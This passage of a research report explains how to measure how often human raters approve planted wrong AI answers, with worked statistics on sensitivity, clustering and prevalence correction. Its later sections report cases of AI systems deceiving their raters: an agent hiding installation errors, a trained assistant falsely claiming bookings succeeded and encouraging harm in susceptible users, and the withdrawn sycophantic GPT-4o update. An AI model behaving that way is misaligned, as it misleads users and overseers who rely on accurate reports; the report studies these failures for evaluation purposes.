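To measure the effect of awareness, researchers can tell a random subset of raters that the queue contains planted errors and give the others only a general notice about quality checks. If the first group approves 18% of the planted errors and the second 30%, the explicit warning reduced approvals by about 12 percentage points, leaving chance aside. Unmonitored raters may approve more than 30%, because even a general notice can make people careful. Varying the share of wrong answers in both groups would separate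 the effect of awareness from that of prevalence, since the two changed together in the mammogram study.

Researchers can also ask raters afterwards whether they suspected anything, starting with an open question so as not to suggest the answer. They should ask about ordinary items too, for comparison. If raters suspect 12% of the planted answers and 10% of the ordinary ones, they can hardly tell the two kinds apart.

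Discarding every item that a rater suspected was planted can inflate the fooling rate, because people often become suspicious when they find the error. Suppose raters approve 40 of 100 planted wrong answers and later say they suspected 20, all of which they had rejected. Removing those 20 raises the fooling rate from 40% to 50%. If the raters became suspicious because they found the errors, 40% is the better figure. If they were suspicious first and checked harder as a result, the rate without suspicion could be higher than 40%. Researchers should report the rate both with and without the suspected items.

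### Consent, debriefing and training data

Researchers can get raters' consent without revealing which items are planted. They can warn raters beforehand that some answers may contain deliberate errors, which they will identify only at the end, and explain how they will use the results. The warning tells raters that they may be tested, but those who also work in monitored production queues may already expect this.

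Customers commonly reject work from people who fail gold questions, and several of the workers Bates and colleagues interviewed had lost money because of automated checks. Such penalties are hard to justify when researchers have chosen an item because it fools careful people. Researchers can still motivate raters with a bonus for accuracy, as long as those who fall for such an item keep their basic pay and their place on the platform.

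Researchers have to wait until the last rater has finished before debriefing anyone, or early participants may warn the others. They should identify and correct the planted answers, because a rater who has read a persuasive case for a false medical claim may otherwise go on believing it. Hired raters are also more suitable than members of the public who have asked an AI system for advice, since those people may believe a planted answer and act on it.

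Developers also have to keep planted answers and their ratings out of the data they use to train models. If a queue of 1,000 answers contains 50 planted errors and 19 natural ones, and raters approve 40% of both, they mistakenly approve 20 planted answers and about 8 natural ones. A reward model trained on all the ratings would get most of its mistaken approvals from answers that researchers wrote to deceive people. Correct rejections can also distort training by teaching the reward model to recognise artificial errors that the developer's model seldom makes. If the planted text enters a later model's training data, that model may repeat the false claims or recognise the test items.

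Houston's laboratory has a similar problem, because it has to keep its test samples out of the national DNA database. It does this by comparing unknown profiles with an internal list that includes its staff and the samples it has bought. For fingerprint tests, it invents only property and non-violent crimes, because its examiners search and register prints from those cases in the local database alone. These precautions limit what the programme can test, and the DNA tests have to stop before the database search.

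A developer can mark planted items in a record kept outside the rating software, then use it to remove them before anyone assembles training data. Raters must not be able to see the mark. A Houston examiner identified one test because the evidence history showed that the quality division had handled the item. The developer also has to remove edited copies of planted items, comparisons that include them, and raters' comments about them.

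Developers who want to train on planted errors, as OpenAI did with CriticGPT, should take the labels from the answer key, not from raters, who may have been fooled. They should set aside different items for measuring the raters.

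## How is the rate calculated, and how is fooling told apart from guessing or carelessness?

Researchers keep the planted answers hidden from raters and out of the training data, then record whether raters approve or reject each one. A rater may have approved a wrong answer because it was convincing, because they guessed, or because they never read it. A hypothetical study with round numbers shows how well counts of approvals and rejections can distinguish these cases.

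In this invented study, ten raters each judge 30 answers: ten persuasive wrong answers, ten plain wrong ones and ten clean items. The plain wrong answers state the same false conclusions as the persuasive ones, without the supporting argument. No rater sees both versions of an answer, and each version goes to only one rater.

| Kind of answer | Judgements | Approved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Persuasive wrong answer | 100 | 62 |
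| Plain wrong answer | 100 | 35 |
| Clean item | 100 | 85 |

### The fooling rate and the effect of persuasion

The fooling rate for persuasive answers is 62%, but another 100 judgements would probably give a somewhat different figure. The textbook 95% interval for a rate *p* from *n* judgements is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This formula works badly for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) bases its intervals on an adjustment that adds two successes and two failures before the calculation. With 64 approvals out of 104, the interval runs from about 52% to 71%. The interval accounts only for chance, so a mistake in the answer key would add to the uncertainty.

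The 62% includes people who would have approved the false conclusion however it was presented. Some already believed it, some knew too little to question it, and some approved without reading. The 35% approval rate for the plain versions shows how common such approvals are. The difference of 27 percentage points is the effect of persuasion. If the judgements are independent, its standard error is about 7 points and its 95% interval runs from about 14 to 40.

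A rater who doesn't know what colour the sun looks from space is equally ignorant whether the answer just says "yellow" or adds a story about NASA's cameras. Ignorance alone therefore gives them no reason to approve the longer answer more often, although it may leave them more open to the story.

Approving everything unread also affects both versions. Suppose 20 of every 100 judgements come from raters who do this. They account for 20 of the 62 approvals of persuasive answers and 20 of the 35 approvals of plain ones. The other 80 judgements of each version include 42 approvals for the persuasive version and 15 for the plain one, so persuasion raises approval by 27/80, or about 34 percentage points, among raters who read the answers. Raters who approve everything make persuasion look weaker than it is, but they can't create an effect. Raters who skim are harder to separate because they may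 approve an answer for looking thorough, and the 27-point difference includes them.

The comparison fails if the plain answers also contain more obvious mistakes, since part of the difference would come from those mistakes. The comparison also measures only the net effect. If the argument wins over 30 people in 100 and puts off 3, the measured effect is 27 percentage points.

### Ability and willingness to reject

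A fooling rate also depends on how readily raters reject answers, right or wrong. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate this readiness from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) write in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the theory applies wherever people must tell two types of stimulus apart. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to people who check AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

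The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of how wrong it is. Wrong answers give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The rater rejects an answer when the impression passes a certain cut-off, called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and right answers, measured in standard deviations:

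*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong answers rejected) − *z*(share of clean items rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. The invented raters rejected 38% of the persuasive answers, 65% of the plain ones and 15% of the clean items:

- persuasive: *z*(0.38) − *z*(0.15) = −0.305 + 1.036 = 0.73
- plain: *z*(0.65) − *z*(0.15) = 0.385 + 1.036 = 1.42

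A *d*′ of 0 means that raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The persuasive text roughly halved *d*′, though each value has a standard error of about 0.2 with 100 judgements of each kind.

Now suppose the developer starts fining raters for every mistake they approve. They become stricter and reject 50% of the persuasive answers, but also 23% of the clean items. The fooling rate has fallen from 62% to 50%, but *d*′ is still about 0.74. The raters have moved their cut-off but are no better at recognising wrong answers. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments with people, payoffs likewise shift the criterion but not the observer's capacity.

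Persuasion could also work by moving the cut-off, and the invented study can't rule this out because its clean items are ordinary right answers. Researchers would need persuasive right answers as well. If raters approved 95% of those, *d*′ for persuasive answers would be *z*(0.38) − *z*(0.05) = 1.34, close to the 1.42 for plain ones, and persuasiveness would have mainly made raters readier to approve any answer. If they approved only 85%, it would have made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Wen and colleagues' results fit the second pattern better, since RLHF raised approval mainly for wrong answers.

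Sensitivity also helps to compare studies that ask raters to approve single answers with those that ask them to choose between two. In theory, a rater shown a right and a wrong answer together will choose the right one with probability Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of *z*. A *d*′ of 0.73 gives a probability of 70%. The same raters could approve 62% of persuasive wrong answers shown alone but prefer only 30% of them to a right answer.

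These conversions assume that impressions of right and wrong answers are equally spread out, which may not hold if some persuasive answers are excellent and others absurd. Researchers can relax the assumption by collecting confidence ratings, as the perception study *Visual processing* does. They also need an adjustment when calculating *d*′ for each rater, because *z* is infinite for someone who rejects none of ten answers. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which tests whether people can recognise AI teammates, adds a half to each count and one to each total. Rejecting 0 of 10 then becomes 0.5/11, or 4.5%. The same study gave people a "not sure" option and left those responses out of *d*′.

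### Guessing, and pointing to the error

Some rejections of wrong answers are lucky guesses. The invented raters rejected 15% of clean items, where there was nothing to find. If they also reject 15% of the wrong answers they fail to recognise, the share they truly recognise is

(*H* − *F*)/(1 − *F*)

where *H* is the share of wrong answers rejected and *F* the share of clean items rejected. This gives (0.38 − 0.15)/0.85, or 27%, for persuasive answers and 59% for plain ones. About 11 of the 38 rejections of persuasive answers were therefore lucky.

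This correction treats recognition as all or nothing, while signal detection theory treats it as a matter of degree. Raters probably often have only a vague suspicion, so the 27% depends on a doubtful assumption and should appear alongside the raw rates.

When raters must choose between two options, pure guessing gives 50% correct answers, and the share corrected for guessing is 2*P* − 1, where *P* is the share they get right. Someone who gets 65% right would know 30% of the answers and guess the rest. The result can also be negative. Raters on Wen and colleagues' reading task judged only 35% of one set of wrong answers correctly, which gives −30%, so guessing alone can't explain their score.

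Verdicts on single answers have no such benchmark, because raters who can't tell right answers from wrong ones might approve 50% of each, or 90%. The invented raters approved 62% of persuasive answers but 85% of clean items, so they could partly tell the two apart.

Asking raters to point to the error removes most of the luck. If each answer has ten sentences, one of which contains the error, raters choosing a sentence at random in the 11 lucky rejections would pick the right one about once. *Application of Ideal Observer for Thresholded Data in Search Task* describes localisation ROC, a version of signal detection that medical imaging researchers use when the target could be anywhere. It counts a detection only if the observer also locates the target correctly.

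People can sense that something is wrong without knowing where it is. *Finding cancer in mammograms* asked observers to locate a mass after they had correctly reported that an image contained one. When dense breast tissue was shown for a quarter of a second, they located the mass correctly 10.8% of the time. Allowing a wider margin of error raised this to 20.4%, compared with 9.1% by chance. The researchers attribute part of the failure to imprecise responses and to variation between the images. A rater with ten minutes and a program to run is in a very different position, but the measured success rate still depends on how strictly answers are graded.

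A persuasive wrong answer may have no single faulty sentence, so researchers can instead ask raters for the correct conclusion or for the evidence that the argument leaves out. Raters are much less likely to guess either of these than to guess the right verdict. Because the extra question makes raters more careful, some of them should give only a verdict, for comparison.

### Why 100 judgements can be worth 53

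The interval of 52% to 71% treats the 100 judgements as independent, but each rater made ten of them. A trusting rater will approve more of their ten than a suspicious one, so ten judgements from one person provide less information than one from each of ten people.

The usual correction is the design effect, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives as

1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of judgements per rater and ρ is the correlation between judgements by the same rater. With ten items each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the 100 judgements are worth 100/1.9, or about 53. The interval widens to roughly 48% to 74%. Most correlations in practice fall between 0 and 0.20, according to the same article, which is about groups of students. At 0.20, the 100 judgements would be worth only 36.

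A small correlation matters more when each rater does a lot of work. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that a correlation of 0.01 more than triples standard errors when each group has 1,000 observations. Developers face this problem when they employ a few contractors who each do thousands of ratings.

Giving the same raters more items helps less and less. If *k* raters judge *m* items each, their judgements provide as much information as *km*/(1 + ρ(*m* − 1)) independent ones, which never exceeds *k*/ρ. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.1 therefore can't provide more information than 100 independent judgements, however many items they judge. If each rater gives the same verdict on every item, ten raters provide only as much information as ten independent judgements. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes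 this extreme case for patients within a practice.

Differences in how trusting raters are matter less for the 27-point effect of persuasion, because every rater judged both kinds of wrong answer. A trusting rater approves more answers of both kinds, so the trust largely cancels in the difference. If some raters are much more susceptible to persuasion than others, that variation doesn't cancel, but researchers can allow for it by calculating the difference for each rater and analysing those ten differences.

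Verdicts on the same answer can also be correlated. If five people judge each of 20 persuasive answers and that correlation is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2, so the 100 judgements give about as much information as 45 independent ones. Researchers who want results that hold for persuasive answers in general need many answers as well as many raters.

### How many items a study needs

Rearranging the formula for the interval gives the number of judgements needed for a margin of error *E*:

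*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*E*² × (1 + ρ(*m* − 1))

For a rate near 62% and a margin of error of 5 points, the first part gives about 362 judgements. With ten items per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the study needs about 688 judgements from 69 raters. If each rater judges 50 items instead, it needs 43 raters but about 2,140 judgements. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of judgements.

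Smaller differences take more judgements to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 62%, researchers need about 50 independent judgements of each kind of wrong answer. For a rise from 35% to 45%, they need about 370 of each. A study with 100 of each could easily miss a 10-point effect, so failing to detect a difference would not show that persuasion had no effect.

### From the test to a live queue

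Half of all the approved answers in the invented study were wrong (97 of 182), but only because the researchers made two-thirds of the answers wrong. A developer wants to know how many approved answers are wrong in ordinary work. If *w* is the share of wrong answers in the live queue, *f* the fooling rate and *h* the share of right answers approved, then

share of approved answers that are wrong = *wf*/(*wf* + (1 − *w*)*h*)

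Suppose 20% of the live answers are wrong, and all of them are as persuasive as the test items. For 1,000 answers, the raters would give these verdicts:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong answers | 124 | 76 | 200 |
| Right answers | 680 | 120 | 800 |
| Total | 804 | 196 | 1,000 |

About 15% of the approved answers are wrong (124 of 804), down from 20% before review. Of the rejected answers, 61% are right. If the live mistakes resembled the plain ones, about 9% of approved answers would be wrong. If only 5% of live answers were wrong, but all of those were persuasive, the figure would be just under 4%.

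All this assumes that raters behave the same way in the live queue as in the test, but people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare. If *w* is 5%, a rise in the fooling rate from 62% to 80% would raise the share of approved answers that are wrong from 3.7% to 4.7%.

The raters in the table approved 80.4% of the answers, close to the 80% that are right, because their 124 mistaken approvals nearly balanced their 120 mistaken rejections. A developer who compared only the two percentages might conclude that the raters were nearly perfect. Lee and colleagues show that uncorrected judgements overstate accuracy when it is low and understate it when it is high. With the error rates here, approval equals accuracy at about 80.5%. If the model improved until 95% of its answers were right, approval would rise only to about 84%, so a gain of 15 points would look like a gain of less than 4.

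### Working back from approvals to wrong answers

Developers usually see only the approval rate and would like to infer how many answers are wrong. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), show that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate and explain how to adjust it. For an approval rate *A*, the adjustment is

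*w* = (*h* − *A*)/(*h* − *f*)

With *A* at 80.4%, this gives (0.85 − 0.804)/(0.85 − 0.62), or 20%, as it should. But the result depends on dividing by the gap between the two approval rates, here 0.23, and this magnifies every error in the numerator more than four times. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance. In the notation used here it is

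[*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + *w*²*f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *w*)²*h*(1 − *h*)/*m*₂]/(*h* − *f*)²

where *n* is the number of live ratings, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of judgements of known wrong answers and clean items. The next table uses 1,000 live ratings and 100 judgements of each kind of test item. It assumes that 20% of live answers are wrong and that raters approve 85% of right ones, and it ignores clustering.

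| Fooling rate | Gap between approval rates | Live approval rate | Standard error of the estimated share of wrong answers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 35% | 50 points | 75.0% | 7 points |
| 62% | 23 points | 80.4% | 14 points |
| 75% | 10 points | 83.0% | 32 points |
| 80% | 5 points | 84.0% | 64 points |

Even with a 62% fooling rate, the 95% interval for the share of wrong answers runs from zero to almost half. With an 80% fooling rate, the estimate is useless. If raters approve right and wrong answers equally often, the approval rate is the same however many answers are wrong, and the formula divides by zero. The estimate is therefore least reliable when raters are easiest to fool, which is when a developer most needs it.

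Collecting more live ratings barely helps. With 4,000 of them, the standard error for a 62% fooling rate falls only from 14 to 13 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean items, because most live answers are right. Raising the number of clean judgements from 100 to 400 reduces the standard error to about 9 points. Lee and colleagues recommend running a small pilot to find which kind of test item contributes more uncertainty, then collecting more of that kind.

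Edwards and colleagues give a medical example of the same problem. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate. Much of that uncertainty arises because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

The corrected estimate can also fall below zero, and Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) say in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* that this happens often. If the approval rate in the invented queue were 87%, the formula would put the share of wrong answers at −9%. That could be due to chance, or to the live raters being more lenient than those in the test. Izbicki and colleagues also object to treating the test's error rates as known. Rogan and Gladen's interval allows for uncertainty in those rates,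 but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that it performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation.

One alternative is resampling, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses to correct for the errors of an AI classifier that decides whether two reviewers raised similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew whole papers at random, redrew the classifier's error rates and recalculated the result. A study of human raters could redraw whole raters in the same way, which would also account for clustering.

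Resampling doesn't help if the error rates change between the test and the live queue. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how much they can vary depending on which model wrote the answers. When the AI judge Mistral Large marked answers to biology questions, the gap *h* − *f*, known as Youden's J, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. Using one model's error rates to correct the other's results can reverse which model appears better. Human raters may be more consistent, but Wen and colleagues found that the rate at which raters were fooled rose sharply between two versions of the same model. Developers should therefore measure the rates again whenever the model changes.

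A low rejection rate is especially weak evidence of quality. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge checked customer transactions handled by AI agents and missed most of the known kinds of defect. The paper calculates that if such a check reported defects in 10% of cases, with no false alarms, the true rate would be 29% to 56%. It calls this an illustration because it measured the judge's catch rate by kind of defect, not case by case. It concludes, more cautiously, that a check that misses most defects will undercount them by a large but unknown amount.

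### Does an approval express a belief?

Approval counts don't show whether raters held the opinions they recorded. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this using choice blindness, a method in which experimenters secretly replace what someone chose and check whether the person notices. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and sometimes had to explain their choice on a separate page. For four of the 20 pairs, that page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants objected in 18 of 200 cases (9%).

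Wu gives a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of swaps that went undetected, but this treats the 200 cases as independent, and only 11 people made the 18 objections. Depending on how the objections were distributed among those people, the correlation within a person was between about 0.19 and 0.44, so the 200 cases carried as much information as 87 to 127 independent ones. The interval should be roughly 83% to 95%, which still means that most swaps went undetected.

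However, people can notice the swap without objecting. Nine people who never objected described it in a questionnaire afterwards. In 21% of cases, people's explanations praised something that appeared only in the response they had rejected. One person had chosen a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other response, which called Lucifer a planet. In 34.5% of cases, the explanation matched the response the person had originally chosen, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. AI raters sorted the explanations, with some manual checks.

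The swap changed only the page people saw, not the recorded choice, so the experiment doesn't show that stored preferences are wrong. It also doesn't measure fooling, because the pairs had no answer key. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, which suggests that many pairs were hard to choose between. Someone with a firm reason to reject an answer might notice a swap more often.

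For studies of fooling, the experiment mainly weakens the evidence from raters' explanations. A rater who praises an answer's statistics may be describing what is on the screen rather than what made them approve the answer. The explanations for undetected swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so neither measure would identify them. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking raters to record their reasons before the verdict, while the answer is still visible.

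Raters may also change their opinions from one occasion to the next. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. In one dataset, a person gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a friendly greeting, scores of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In the other, people rated how harmful requests were. When two requests meant the same thing but were worded differently, the same person's ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time.

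Ghafouri and colleagues say inattention doesn't fully explain this inconsistency, because it persisted among people who passed attention checks. They argue that people often have no settled opinion and make one up when asked. More consistent people also rated requests about 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the least consistent people reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests, but without an answer key there is no way to tell which verdicts were right.

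These were ratings of harm and general quality, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Whether a program works has a definite answer, so a rater who can check it has less need to improvise an opinion. But a rater who can't follow the program may have to improvise much as someone would when asked to score a greeting.

Having raters judge some items twice would show how many approvals are unsettled. Suppose the invented raters judge the 100 persuasive answers again a few weeks later. They approve 52 both times, reject 28 both times and change their minds about 20. If raters approve unsettled cases half the time, 20 changes imply 40 unsettled cases, because half of the unsettled cases would get the same verdict twice by chance. Of the original 62 approvals, about 42 would then be settled and 20 would be due to chance.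 Raters who remember their first verdict will look more settled than they are, and anyone who approves everything is perfectly consistent, so the plain wrong answers are still necessary.

Researchers can test whether an answer changed raters' beliefs by asking the original question again at the end, before the debriefing and with the answer no longer on the screen. If 50% of raters who read the persuasive version then give the false answer, compared with 30% of those who read the plain version, the argument probably changed the beliefs of about 20 in 100 raters. If the two percentages are equal, the argument led raters to approve the answer but didn't leave them with a lasting false belief.

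## What does a measured fooling rate say about whether training rewards deception?

An approval counts the same in training whether or not the rater still believes the answer a week later. Training makes a model more likely to write answers that raters approve more often than the alternatives, so researchers need to compare the fooling rate with the approval rates for other kinds of answer to tell whether training rewards deception. In the invented study, raters approved 85% of right answers, 35% of plain wrong ones and 62% of persuasive wrong ones.

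### When a persuasive wrong answer pays

Suppose a model earns one point for an approval and nothing for a rejection, and let *q* be the chance that an honest attempt produces the right answer. The model could answer in three ways.

| Way of answering | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Try to be right and write plainly | 0.85*q* + 0.35(1 − *q*) |
| Try to be right and write persuasively | 0.85*q* + 0.62(1 − *q*) |
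| Argue for a wrong answer without trying to be right | 0.62 |

Writing persuasively raises a model's average approval rate by 0.27(1 − *q*) compared with writing plainly, where *q* is the share of questions it answers correctly, so training rewards persuasive writing in any model that is sometimes wrong. The model doesn't have to know which of its answers are wrong, because raters approve more of its mistakes if it writes persuasively all the time. The average gain is 13.5 percentage points for a model that is right half the time and about 1.4 for one that is right 95% of the time, but both gain 27 points on the questions they get wrong.

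Giving up on being right pays better than a plain honest attempt when

0.62 > 0.35 + 0.50*q*, or *q* < 0.27/0.50 = 54%

If *f* is the approval rate for persuasive wrong answers, *g* for plain wrong ones and *h* for right ones, the threshold is (*f* − *g*)/(*h* − *g*).

But a model that tries to be right and also writes persuasively earns 0.23*q* more than one that gives up. The 54% threshold therefore matters only if a model can't do both, for example because it must use limited space either to work out the answer or to argue for one. Trading some accuracy for persuasiveness can also raise the reward. A model that is right 90% of the time when it writes plainly would earn the same reward if it became persuasive and its accuracy fell to about 78%.

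These results assume that raters behave in training as they did in the test, that the reward model reproduces their approvals, and that failed honest attempts look like the plain wrong answers. They also assume that persuasive writing doesn't change how often raters approve right answers, and that approval is the only source of reward. Other rewards can change the threshold considerably. If an automatic checker caught half of all wrong answers and gave them no reward, the threshold would fall from 54% to 20%. Even if all these assumptions held, a threshold estimated from 100 independent judgements of each kind of answer would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

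The same 62% fooling rate can go with very different incentives. Persuasion would earn no extra approval if raters also approved 62% of plain wrong answers, but a persuasive wrong answer would earn as much approval as a right one if they approved only 62% of right answers. Stricter raters can even create a stronger incentive to give up on finding the right answer. If they approved 20% of persuasive wrong answers, 2% of plain ones and 30% of right ones, the threshold would be 64%, meaning that a model with a lower chance of being right would earn more approval by writing a persuasive wrong answer than by trying to solve the task.

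Researchers also need to measure how often raters approve an honest "I don't know". If they approve 40% of such replies, a model that can't find the answer will get more reward on average by bluffing if raters approve more than 40% of its bluffs.

### When raters cannot see the mistake

A wrong answer can fool raters without a persuasive argument if they can't see what is wrong with it. In an example by Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software packages and a rater reads only the log. The agent can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log doesn't mention a package, the rater can't tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error.

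A hypothetical example shows when a rater would reward hiding an error. Suppose a visible failure loses the user 4 points, a hidden one loses 10 because nobody repairs it, and skipping the package loses none. A rater who thinks a silent log conceals a failure with probability *p* will value that log at −10*p*. If *p* is below 40%, the rater will prefer the silent log to an error message, although a hidden failure always harms the user more than a visible one. In simulations with an artificial rater, Lang and colleagues found that the agent stopped hiding errors at the level of suspicion their calculation had predicted.

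More suspicion isn't always better, though. In their second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the agent turns on detailed logging, which the user would rather not read. A rater who assumes that no message means the agent did nothing will push it to turn on detailed logging. Lang's team call this overjustification, and call the hidden error deceptive inflation.

Their proof that at least one of these problems must occur applies when partial information leads training away from the best behaviour. The gap between how good the agent's work looks and how good it is equals the rater's average overestimate minus the average underestimate. Behaviour that looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse has a larger gap, so the average overestimate must be higher or the average underestimate lower. The theorem assumes sensible raters, unlimited comparisons, and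 observations that depend only on what happened. It does not estimate how large either problem will be.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, the same reasoning gives

approval rate − accuracy = (1 − *q*)*f* − *q*(1 − *h*)

where *f* is now the fooling rate for all the model's wrong answers. If training raises approval and leaves accuracy unchanged, raters must be approving more wrong answers, rejecting fewer right ones, or both. The approval rate can't distinguish these changes, but known-answer items can. The raters in the study must see only what they would see in ordinary work, because a complete log would reveal errors that production raters have no chance of finding.

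*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar problem in a model trained on simulated users' ratings. In one task, the assistant tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned it. The assistant, a small model called Llama-3-8B-Instruct, learned to claim that the bookings had succeeded, even though Meta had already trained it to be safe.

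### Why the rate goes out of date

Williams's team then tried to stop the lying by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant no longer learned to lie about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. A fooling rate for false booking confirmations would not have predicted how users would respond to this tactic.

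A fooling rate can go out of date even if no new tactic appears. In the invented study, raters approved 62% of persuasive wrong answers and 35% of plain ones. At those rates, if 10% of a model's wrong answers are persuasive and the rest are plain, raters will approve about 38% of its wrong answers. If training raises the persuasive share to 80%, they will approve about 57%, although they are no easier to fool with either kind. Repeating the test with the original items would again give 62% and 35%, so the developer would not see the increase.

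Developers therefore have to sample answers from the new model, verify them and measure the rate again. They can use the original items as a control. If raters approve more of the new model's mistakes but the same share of the old items, the answers have probably changed. A rise in both suggests that the raters have become more lenient. Wen and colleagues found higher fooling rates after RLHF, though their critics doubt that ordinary training would have such a large effect.

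A single test at the end of training may come too late, because in the simulated-user experiments harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The reward model also needs testing on new answers, because it was trained on ratings of older ones and may score a new kind of mistake more highly than people would.

### An average can hide the people at risk

A model that can tell its users apart may fool only the most susceptible ones. In another task, Williams and colleagues simulated users who talked to a chatbot therapist about problems such as the temptation to use drugs. Some had descriptions implying that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and only these users gave it good ratings when it encouraged harmful behaviour.

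Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model could learn from other differences between the groups, so the descriptions didn't have to call anyone gullible. Training didn't change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language.

The 2% result shows that a small group of users can be enough to teach a model this behaviour. It doesn't estimate how many real people a chatbot could manipulate, because the users were artificial and the researchers chose situations where they expected trouble.

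An average approval rate can hide an incentive to give harmful answers to a small group of susceptible users. In an invented example, the susceptible 2% of users approve 90% of harmful answers and 40% of honest ones, while everyone else approves 5% of harmful answers and 80% of honest ones. A model that gives harmful answers only to the susceptible group earns an average approval of 80.2%, one point more than a model that is honest with everyone. A developer who saw only the averages across all users, 6.7% for harmful answers and 79.2% for honest ones, might conclude that training would discourage harmful answers.

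A study with ten randomly chosen raters would have an 82% chance of including nobody from that 2%. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, and 2% of them would be ten million people. Researchers can look for such groups by reporting results for each rater and sampling more of the answers given to users who seem vulnerable.

Paid raters are harder to target. Williams's team point out that a model usually knows nothing about who will rate its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. This changes when raters hold the conversation themselves and reveal something about who they are.

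A model that knows nothing about the rater can still adapt its answers to the question. The average of 62% could combine topics on which raters approve 90% of persuasive wrong answers with others on which they approve 34%. If raters approve 85% of right answers on every topic, training would reward persuasive wrong answers more than right ones on the first group of topics, even for a model that always knows the truth. Researchers should therefore also report fooling rates by topic.

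### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after completing the rollout. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully allowed for how people's interactions with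 ChatGPT change over time.

Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. Within days it concluded that this had been a mistake. OpenAI published no approval rates and called its account of the causes an early assessment, so the case does not show how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings.

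A known-answer test could have detected part of the problem. Researchers could have written questions in which the user makes a checkable mistake, collected replies from the old and new versions of the model, and asked other users to rate them. Suppose the old version endorsed 10% of the mistakes and the new one 30%, and users approved 70% of the endorsements but only 50% of the corrections. Overall approval would rise from 52% to 56% while accuracy fell from 90% to 70%. Researchers could see from the endorsement counts that the model had become worse, and from the approval rates why users seemed to like it more.

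The test would have to use the final model, because testing each change separately could miss an effect that appeared only when OpenAI combined them. The test also couldn't cover much of what OpenAI objected to. There is no answer key for how warmly a model should reply to someone angry with a friend, although experts might agree about extreme cases. Ratings of single replies also won't show whether constant reassurance harms people over several weeks.

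### Does approval become the model's goal?

Researchers disagree about what such rewards do to a model. Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) that systematic mistakes by raters favour models that pursue approval itself. She imagines a company that trains an extremely capable model largely on human judgements of its work, makes it as powerful as possible and takes only basic safety measures. She uses this scenario to show what more serious precautions would have to prevent, and doesn't claim that it will happen.

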